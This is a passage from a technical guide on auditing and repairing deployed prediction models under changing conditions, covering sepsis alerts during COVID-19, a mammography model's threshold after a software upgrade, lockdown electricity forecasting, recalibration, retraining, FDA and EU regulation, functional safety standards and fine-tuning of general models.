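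Finlayson and colleagues favour the second explanation. They say the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's AI committee, mentions both explanations. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell how much each contributed. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have correctly identified very sick people. But hospitals had designed their responses to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, and those responses may not have suited COVID-19.

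Pausing the alerts was reasonable even without knowing the cause, because nurses had little time to check them. A hospital that pauses alerts can keep calculating scores in the background while it investigates and decides when to resume. The hospital could also have noticed the problem from the share of patients with an alert, without waiting for complaints or outcomes. Across the 24 hospitals, that share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks, and it reached 15% two weeks after the first case.

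Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no sudden rise in alerts during the pandemic at the two German hospitals they studied. Each hospital's models had been developed on its own records, but the patients and alert rules also differed from those at the hospitals where alerts surged, so this doesn't show that local training prevented a surge.

### A software upgrade on mammography machines

In breast screening, doctors examine X-rays of the breast, called mammograms, and recall a woman for more tests if they see something suspicious. Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial model that reads mammograms, on past images from 55,916 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Mia gives each set of images a score from 0 to 1. At the threshold of 0.1117 that its developer had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

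Mia's AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the threshold was the obvious thing to change. The researchers gave 16,204 screens from the region to the developer, which chose a new threshold of 0.2938. They then looked at the recall rate over time and found that it jumped on a different date for each of four machines. Data stored with the images showed that each jump followed an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates were between 8% and 13% before the upgrades and between 24% and 39% afterwards.

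The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause. A change in the women coming for screening would be unlikely to reach each machine in the same month as its upgrade. Nobody updated Mia during the study. The upgrade altered the images in some way that affected the model but barely changed the human readers' recall rates.

The developer then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The table gives the results for 45,444 screens that the developer had not used to choose the thresholds.

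| | Women recalled | Cancers found, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 |
| Mia, new thresholds | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 |

Compared with the original threshold, the new thresholds would have avoided 16,033 recalls and missed 21 more cancers that the screening service found. Whether that is acceptable is a medical decision. The recall rate was still above the 9% that British screening allows, although that limit applies to the combined decision of two readers. The adjustment also needed more data than many screening centres have. So few women with cancer had been screened since the upgrade that the researchers had to add 35 cases.

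No patient was affected, because the study used old images. In live use, the same upgrade would have roughly tripled Mia's recalls until someone found the cause. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography model had similar trouble and needed a new threshold when researchers ran it at 12 British sites. Operators should therefore record the machine's software version with every image. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists at least nine versions from one manufacturer in a single collection of mammograms. Operators should also log the model's version, because companies update their models regularly, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* points out.

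### French electricity forecasts during lockdown

Electricity companies forecast demand because they must match supply to it at every moment. The French company EDF uses a model that adds up the effects of the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. In March 2020, France went into lockdown and demand fell. The data feed and the weather records were fine, but the relation between the calendar and demand had changed, and weekday demand began to look like Saturday demand.

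Forecasters noticed the decline quickly because they could compare each forecast with actual demand almost at once. Experts had to correct the forecasts by hand, according to *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020). The three researchers, who work at EDF, then tested ways for the model to adapt. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

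| Method | September to mid-March | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on French lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjusted using Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
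| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Kalman filter multiplies each effect in the model by a factor and corrects that factor after every observation:

new factor = old factor + gain × (actual demand − forecast)

For a single effect of size 1, the gain is P/(P + σ²), where P is the uncertainty about the factor and σ² is the variance of the random noise in demand. P is small after years of stable data. If it is 0.01σ², the gain is about 1%, so the filter corrects only about a hundredth of its error each day. Obst and colleagues marked the start of lockdown as a break by adding σ² to P, which raises the gain in this example to about 50%. Adding the break, whose date a person had to supply, reduced the error in the first month from 3.66% to 2.73%.

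Italy went into lockdown a week before France, and adjusting the French model to match the change in Italian electricity demand gave the most accurate forecasts at first. Over the first two days, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the original. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and by the second period the adjusted model was much less accurate than the original. Data from another site can help in an emergency, but someone has to check whether they are still helping.

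The Saturday forecast was poor by itself, but adding it to the combination reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It predicted too little demand while most of the others predicted too much, so their errors partly cancelled.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts and already knew when the lockdown had begun. Still, the best methods brought the error back close to its usual level within about a month.

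Automatic retraining is not always so successful. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, tested three neural networks on demand in New York. One network's error rose from 3.22% to 5.32% after the state's stay-at-home order. Training it only on old weekends lowered the error to 3.85%, but the error was 4.26% when each new week of data was also added as it arrived. All three networks made large errors in the seventh week of this retraining, and the researchers did not find out why.

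In Tomich (2020), *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*, a planning director at a large American grid operator said that forecasts had been too high as demand fell and might become too low as it recovered. A low forecast is more dangerous than a high one because it can leave too few power plants running.

### Comparing the repairs

An operator can usually choose among six repairs.

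| Repair | When it suits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | It may be doing harm, or nobody knows what is wrong | Another way to do the job |
| Correct the data feed | Codes, units or deliveries have changed | A record of what the model used to receive |
| Move the threshold | Ranking is good but there are too many or too few alerts | Recent cases with known outcomes |
| Recalibrate | Ranking is good but the probabilities are wrong | Recent outcomes for both low and high scores |
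| Retrain on local data | Ranking has got worse | Many recent cases and a new validation |
| Replace the model | Retraining doesn't help, or another model does better | A full test of the new model |

The best repair is usually the smallest one that deals with the cause, because a small change is easier to test and undo. Moving a threshold changes one number, while retraining can change the prediction for every patient. Repairs can also be made in sequence. A hospital might switch a model off today, correct the data feed next week and recalibrate once it has enough outcomes.

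### Recalibration on the log-odds scale

Recalibration replaces each predicted probability p with a corrected one, p′:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

The operator finds a and b by fitting this formula to recent outcomes. This is a form of Platt scaling, which Cabanillas Silva and colleagues chose because it suits small datasets.

Suppose a hospital gets a = −0.36 and b = 0.71, the slope to which Kopanitsa's System A had fallen. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.80, the old log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. The new log-odds are −0.36 + 0.71 × 1.386 = 0.624, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.65.

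| Old prediction | Recalibrated prediction |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 85% |

Predictions above about 22% go down and those below go up, which corrects a model whose predictions were too extreme. The intercept and slope must come from the same fit. Audit reports often give an intercept calculated with the slope held at 1, and combining that intercept with a slope of 0.71 would give the wrong probabilities.

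Recalibration also changes the number of alerts unless the hospital adjusts the threshold too. If the hospital keeps alerting at 50%, only patients whose old score was at least 62% will trigger an alert. To alert for the same patients as before, it would have to lower the threshold to 41%.

Recalibration can't restore the model's ability to rank patients, because when b is positive, a patient with a higher old score always gets a higher new score. If the model gave 30% to a patient who developed sepsis and 40% to one who didn't, the recalibrated scores are 28% and 34%, still in the wrong order. System A's AUROC would therefore stay at 0.78. To improve it, the developers would have to change how the model uses its inputs, or give it new ones.

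Fitting a separate formula for each group of patients or type of machine is a partial exception. It can change the order of two patients from different groups, but not of two from the same group.

### Retraining on local data

If a model's ranking has got worse, the usual remedy is to retrain it. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the lost performance retraining can recover. The tool is a set of models that predict whether nursing-home residents will need help with nine everyday activities, such as eating and bathing. Its developers had trained it on patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 97% of whom were men. The new study covered 843,836 residents elsewhere, most of them women.

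The researchers first tested the models unchanged. They then adapted them using data from 80% of the new residents, built other models from scratch on the same data, and tested both sets of models on the remaining 20%. The table gives average AUROCs for the models designed for residents with no earlier assessment.

| Prediction | Original patients | New residents, unchanged | Adapted | Built from scratch |
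|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current need for help | 0.795 | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| In 3 months | 0.761 | 0.595 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| In 6 months | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| In 12 months | 0.725 | 0.592 | 0.683 | 0.682 |

Adaptation recovered about half to two-thirds of the loss. The models built from scratch did no better, so much of the remaining gap probably exists because needs are harder to predict from these inputs in the new population. An operator should therefore compare a retrained model with the best model anyone can build locally, as well as with its score at the original site.

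With this much data, starting from the old model brought no real advantage. Adaptation should be more useful to a nursing home with few records. Ngana and colleagues also adapted the models using 0.01% to 50% of the training data and saw gains even with fairly small amounts. They did not report results for models built from scratch on equally small amounts, so it is unclear how much the old model contributed.

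After adaptation, the models for residents with an earlier assessment had an AUROC of about 0.96 at every time horizon, so they predicted needs a year ahead about as well as they predicted current needs. The researchers suggest that earlier needs are a strong guide to later ones. That may be true, but the original models' AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.772 over the same horizons, so an auditor should check whether information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs. The study also included only residents with at least three consecutive years of assessments, which excluded many who died or went home sooner. The researchers reported only AUROC for the adapted models, so the predicted probabilities still need checking.

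Retraining also depends on having recent outcomes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, the sepsis study that compared 2008–2010 with 2017–2019, tested adding 1,500 recent patients without outcomes to the older training data. The resulting model missed about as many sepsis cases as one trained on the older data alone.

### Harm to one group and returning to the old version

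Training usually aims to reduce the average error, so a retrained model can improve overall while getting worse for a small group. Suppose a hospital compares the old and new versions of a sepsis model on the same 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 900 | 90 (10%) | 63 (7%) |
| Surgical | 100 | 10 (10%) | 20 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 83 (8.3%) |

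If a hospital had retrained its sepsis model in April 2020, the overall error rate could have fallen while the rate for surgical patients doubled. The recent records would have contained many COVID-19 patients with fever and few patients recovering from planned operations. The new version might then have given fever less weight as a sign of bacterial sepsis, which could be dangerous for someone with an infected surgical wound.

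Before retraining, the operator should decide how much worse the results for any group may become. It should then run both versions on the same recent patients, none of whom contributed to the training. If only one group suffers, the hospital could keep the old version for that group. (For a product that a regulator has cleared, the maker may need permission for the new version unless the regulator approved such changes in advance.)

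The old version must stay available even if the new one passes these tests. Harm to a small group may become clear only months later, when enough outcomes are known. The shift may also reverse, as when a lockdown ends and weekday patterns no longer resemble Saturday patterns.

To return to an earlier version of a model, the operator needs the old model file, its threshold, its recalibration formula and the code that prepared its inputs. For example, if a screening centre went back to Mia's threshold for software version 1.7 while its machines ran version 1.8, it would recall far too many women. Restoring an old version helps only when a model update caused the problem. At Michigan, nobody had changed the model before the surge in alerts, so there was no better version to return to.

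## Using regulators' rules and incident records in an audit

Besides testing and monitoring a model, an auditor can look it up in regulators' files, though these are less informative than people tend to assume. For a model that the FDA has cleared, the files can show what evidence the maker submitted, whether the maker has recalled the product and what problems people have reported.

### Clearance by similarity to an older device

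Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker shows the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate, and usually doesn't have to test it on new patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 668 of 691 AI devices (96.7%) were cleared this way. Another 20 took the De Novo route, in which the maker of a new kind of device has to show, without a predicate, that it is safe and effective. Three went through premarket approval, the strictest route.

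Once the FDA has accepted a new kind of device, later products can cite it as their predicate, and others can then cite those. Each product in the chain may closely resemble the one before it, while the last differs a lot from the first. If the evidence for the first was weak, the evidence for the later ones can have the same weakness.

The public summaries often leave out the information an auditor most needs. Of the 691 devices, 47% had a reported sample size (median 300), 18% had reported study locations, and fewer than 5% had demographic data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* looked at a smaller group of devices for bone and joint surgery and found that 22.8% had no reported clinical testing.

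FDA clearance means that the maker satisfied the agency for a stated intended use, but the hospital still needs a local test. The auditor should ask the maker which product was the predicate and which tests used the new model itself.

### Three devices out of 1,357

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for stronger evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

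| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated for patient-centered outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial counted as measuring a patient-centered outcome only if its main measure was an outcome such as death, stroke, hospital readmission or the ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy instead. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

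The true number is probably higher than three, because the researchers found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages and could easily have missed a trial that started after clearance. Some devices, such as software that sharpens a scan, would also be hard to connect to survival. But even if the search missed nine out of ten such evaluations, only about 2% of devices would have one.

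Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite the failures of the Epic Sepsis Model. Hospitals installed that model without FDA clearance, so its failures are an argument for reviewing more software but not evidence about devices the FDA has reviewed.

### Updates approved in advance

The maker of a cleared device normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a law change in late 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to approve specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test the result and what harm the change could do. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without another submission.

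For a sepsis model, a plan might allow retraining on newer records with the same inputs, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 80%. The plan would not let the maker sell the model for use in children if the FDA had cleared it only for adults.

The FDA approves the procedure and may never look at the results for a particular update. An auditor should therefore ask for the plan and a list of every version released under it, then check that the plan allowed each change. The auditor should also ask how often the maker has reused the test set. If the maker tests 20 retrained versions on the same patients and releases the best one, that version's score will probably be too high.

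### Decision-support software outside device review

Many hospital tools have no FDA clearance for an auditor to examine. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on which products the exclusion covers.

Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a law firm's summary, explains that software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, suggests options and lets the clinician assess its reasoning. An example is a program that lists the recommended antibiotics for a patient with diagnosed pneumonia and cites the guideline behind each one. Software will probably count as a device if it interprets images or signals, gives urgent instructions or doesn't show its logic. The hip-fracture detector probably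 counts as a device because it interprets images.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA will use "enforcement discretion" for a middle group of software that gives a single appropriate recommendation but meets all the other conditions. This software is still legally a device, but the agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules against it and could reverse that decision.

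Lawyers disagree about how much the January 2026 guidance changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental deregulation. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes a significant shift, and notes that the next day the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

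For products outside the device definition, an empty FDA record means nothing, because their makers have no duty to file device reports.

### Recalls

An FDA recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the agency's recall records and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, making 182 recall events in total, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

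Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for specialty, clearance period and type of company. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may instead find more faults because they have more customers and larger safety departments, in which case recalls partly reflect how much scrutiny a device gets.

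*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers an overlapping group of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. The link was weaker in a model that adjusted for other features. Devices missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

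The recall rate was 12.1% for software built into equipment and 2.1% for standalone software. Recall statistics are therefore a poor guide to products like sepsis models, which have no hardware that can fail. The most common type of problem reported for the recalled devices was use that the maker had not expected.

### Why gradual decline rarely becomes a report

The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Makers, importers and hospitals must report to it, although hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

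A laboratory instrument that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the 943 reports and a blood-glucose monitor for 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports. The share appears lower in their table, where the four product types with the most reports account for 776, or 82%. By either figure, the database holds very little about most AI devices.

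The reports lack detail. None gives the location of the event, and 73% don't indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports are classified as deaths, but in both cases the family said that the device was unrelated to the death. An auditor can't turn these counts into failure rates without knowing how often people use each device, and a product may have many reports because its maker is diligent about reporting.

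The main problem, which better forms wouldn't solve, is that a report describes one event, while gradual decline shows up only across many patients. Suppose a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk of a disease and 30 of them have it. The model is badly miscalibrated, but no single prediction is a malfunction, because some patients with an 80% risk will be healthy. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it, and nobody reports that.

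Several failures described earlier would not have appeared in MAUDE. Kopanitsa's System A lost its calibration gradually, so it had no single moment of failure. A mammography model that recalls too many women leads to costly and frightening extra tests, but these seldom count as serious injuries.

Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. Their study gives some idea of how much an auditor can infer from a lack of incident reports.

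| Reports or notices found | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
| In at least one source | 77 | 21 (27%) |

A device with reports deserves a closer look, but about half of the recalled devices had none. The 27% figure also overstates how useful reports are as a warning, because some reports may have arrived after the recall, and a European safety notice often announces the same correction as an American recall.

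### The ECRI project

The FDA has begun to look for other ways to track devices after clearance. On November 18, 2026, the head of ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help develop the method. It is meant to measure performance over time where clinicians use the devices, which MAUDE can't do.

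ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, budget or names of participating hospitals, so it's too early to judge the project. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. Like MAUDE, the network will probably miss incidents that people don't notice or choose not to report.

### European and British rules for medical AI

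The European Union's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems to the EU's existing device law. A medical device that contains AI is generally high-risk if it needs a certificate from an outside body before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already covers them |
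| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

From August 2028, makers will have to manage risks throughout a model's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the model so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to monitor the systems they use and stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

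A system already on the market by then will be exempt from most of these duties until its maker significantly changes the design. The 2030 deadline is an exception. The exemption avoids forcing hospitals to replace working software immediately, but it could discourage repairs. A company whose old sepsis model has become less accurate might put off a major redesign because the new version would have to meet the full requirements.

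Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one such standard for high-risk AI so far, which covers quality management. A certificate of compliance with it would show an auditor how a company organises its work, but would not be direct evidence of its model's accuracy.

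The rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements but keeping rules for hospitals on documentation and human oversight, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. This is only a committee position.

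The same reform would change how outside bodies check devices. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that certificates would no longer expire after five years, and that routine audits would take place every two years unless a problem emerged. Makers could themselves certify some software for non-serious conditions. More of the checking would depend on warning signals from use, which is risky if those signals rarely include gradual decline in performance. European device law requires makers to report significant increases in minor incidents, but someone must first recognise each one as an incident.

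The AI Act doesn't govern devices sold in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the ordinary device rules to AI. Since June 2025, makers have had to run a system for monitoring their devices after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) describes MHRA guidance from July 2026 on when software that records and processes consultations counts as a medical device. It also mentions further findings from the AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency and companies work through such questions using real products.

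### Learned safety components in machinery

For factory machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on January 20, 2027. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It's less clear whether this wording covers a model that stops learning before installation.

The July 2026 law moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the regulation's general safety requirements still apply.

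A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used only for convenience, performance or quality control does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. At the rolling mill, a model that recommends when to replace a bearing would probably not be a safety component, but it would become one if it stopped the rolls to protect a worker. An auditor should check what the model is connected to as well as what the supplier calls it, because a plant can turn an advisory model into a safety component by wiring its output to a switch that stops the rolls.

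### Functional safety standards

Functional safety is the part of a machine's or plant's safety that depends on a control system acting correctly, for example by closing a valve when pressure gets too high. The basic international standard is IEC 61508, and related standards cover process plants and machinery. For a function that rarely has to act, IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to the probability that it fails when needed. The last column shows the earlier 3/n rule applied to each limit.

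| Level | Highest probability of failure | Tests without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

These tests must be independent and run under realistic conditions. A plant that records five faults a year would need 60 years of perfect results to support a SIL 2 claim from its own experience. Simulated faults are much quicker to collect but are a poor substitute.

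Engineers usually justify ordinary safety software by writing down exactly what it must do, reviewing the code against that specification, and testing it. The review is hard with a neural network, because nobody wrote the rules it follows. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies AI by how much it can affect a safety function and by whether existing standards are enough to assess it. The two bodies have also been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For now, it is often more practical to let the model advise or optimise while a separate conventional system handles emergencies, as in Google's data centres. The auditor can then assess the conventional system by established methods and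 check that the model can't disable it.

Nuclear regulators have been similarly cautious. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI includes a scale of autonomy, from software that gives people information to software that acts without them. In 2024, the commission and its British and Canadian counterparts issued a paper of principles for developing AI for nuclear uses. The paper creates no new requirements, but it advises matching the safeguards to how much autonomy the AI has and how serious a failure would be.

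### Who can stop a model and who sees its data

| Setting | Who can switch it off | Who must report problems | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Staff whom the hospital authorises | Maker, importer and hospital | Hospital and maker, with individual reports public |
| EU hospital | Hospital staff, while authorities can restrict sales | Mainly the maker | Hospital, maker and authorities, with safety notices public |
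| EU factory | The operator, while authorities can restrict sales | Maker for dangerous products, employer for many accidents | Mostly the operator and supplier |
| US nuclear plant | Licensed operators | The plant's licence holder | Plant and regulator, with most event reports public |

Nuclear plants have the clearest arrangement, since the rules identify who is in control and require a written account of significant events. In hospitals, it is often less clear who has the authority to switch off a model. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide this before installation. The nurse who overrides one alert, the manager who suspends the model on a ward and the committee that allows it back may all be different people. An auditor can ask for the names of those who hold each role, including on nights and weekends.

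An auditor should also check that the contract requires the maker and the hospitals to share results. The maker may see how the system performs at dozens of hospitals without knowing which patients later developed sepsis. Each hospital knows its own patients' outcomes but can't tell whether other hospitals have the same problem.

### Lighter or stronger rules

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed those demands. Certification is slow and expensive, especially for small companies, and patients lose out if it keeps a useful tool off the market. A trial that measures deaths can take years, by which time the maker may have retrained the model several times. Supporters of lighter rules can also point out that makers have recalled only about one in 20 AI devices.

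Recalls and incident reports would miss much of the decline that matters, which weakens that last argument. Abulibdeh and colleagues want proof of benefit to patients. Lee and colleagues suggest prospective testing, or clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports on changes to a device and its conditions of use.

The two sides disagree most about testing before sale, where stricter rules cause the most delay. Routine measurement after sale causes less delay and would be useful whichever side is right. American power plants that use predicted emissions to show compliance already have to repeat an accuracy test every year. A regulator could similarly require a hospital and its supplier to publish a sepsis model's sensitivity, calibration and alert rate each year. Small hospitals would need to pool their results, and the alerts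 would still affect the outcomes used to judge the model, but the published figures could at least show a slow decline.

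## How general models fine-tuned for a domain behave when conditions change

A hospital or plant can fine-tune a general model instead of building a narrow one. The general model has learned from far more varied data than any single site could supply, so it may cope better when conditions change. That depends partly on how much of its earlier learning it keeps after fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning changes

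In pretraining, developers train a whole neural network on broad data, for example by having it predict the next word in billions of pages of text. They can then adapt it to a domain in several ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. Linear probing freezes the network's features and trains only the last layer, called the head, which turns those features into an answer. LoRA, a popular compromise, adds a small number of trainable weights to the inner layers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

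Pretraining might help when conditions change because it draws on a wider range of data. A narrow model trained on one hospital's records may have no useful features for a disease that hospital has never treated, whereas a general model may have learned some from textbooks. But fine-tuning adjusts the features to fit only the fine-tuning examples, so it can damage features that are useful in other conditions.

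The finding that full fine-tuning can be less accurate than linear probing when conditions change goes back to Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They tested both methods on ten collections of photographs, drawings and satellite images, each including some test images that differed from the training images. Average accuracy on familiar images was 85% for full fine-tuning and 83% for linear probing. On the shifted images, it was 59% for full fine-tuning and 66% for linear probing.

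A small example shows how the damage occurs. Suppose the right answer is 20x₁ + 20x₂, and the model calculates

prediction = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ define a feature and v is the head. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 3, which is the right ratio. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0. Linear probing only has to find v = 20/3, and the model is then right for every input. Full fine-tuning, if it starts from v = 0 and takes very small steps, changes v and b₁ together until v = 4 and b₁ = 5. It leaves b₂ at 3, because b₂ has no effect on these examples. The model now calculates 20x₁ + 12x₂. It makes no errors on the fine-tuning data, but at a site where x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it predicts 12 instead of 20.

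As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues train the head first and then the whole network. In the example, the head already fits the data by the second step, so that step changes nothing. In their experiments, this method beat ordinary full fine-tuning by one percentage point on familiar images and ten on shifted ones. They also found that full fine-tuning could do better than training the head alone (linear probing) when the pretrained features were poorer or the shift was small.

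Later medical work doesn't support a simple rule that changing fewer weights is safer. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical image models on images distorted in 40 ways and found that models tuned with LoRA lost nearly twice as much performance as fully fine-tuned ones. LoRA changes few weights, but unlike linear probing, it alters the features. Image distortion is also a different kind of shift from a change of hospital.

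On the same benchmark, medical models lost less than 20% of their performance when answering questions about distorted images, while Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54%. But models tuned with LoRA to mark where something is in an image lost more than 60%, so a model that tolerates distortion on one task may fail on another.

### A health-records model moved from Boston to Chicago

Some general models learn from health records instead of text. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) turned each hospital stay into a sequence of codes for events such as transfers, test results and drugs. They trained a network with one billion weights on 289,677 stays at a Boston hospital to predict the next code. They then used the first 24 hours of a stay to predict four outcomes, either with the features frozen or after fine-tuning the whole network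 on Boston patients.

The researchers tested both versions on 53,991 later stays in Chicago during the COVID-19 pandemic. They then tuned the model further on 6,997 earlier Chicago stays. The table gives AUROCs.

| Outcome | Frozen, Boston | Frozen, Chicago | Fine-tuned, Boston | Fine-tuned, Chicago | Tuned again locally, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
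| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care after the first day | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Ventilator after the first day | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.867 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

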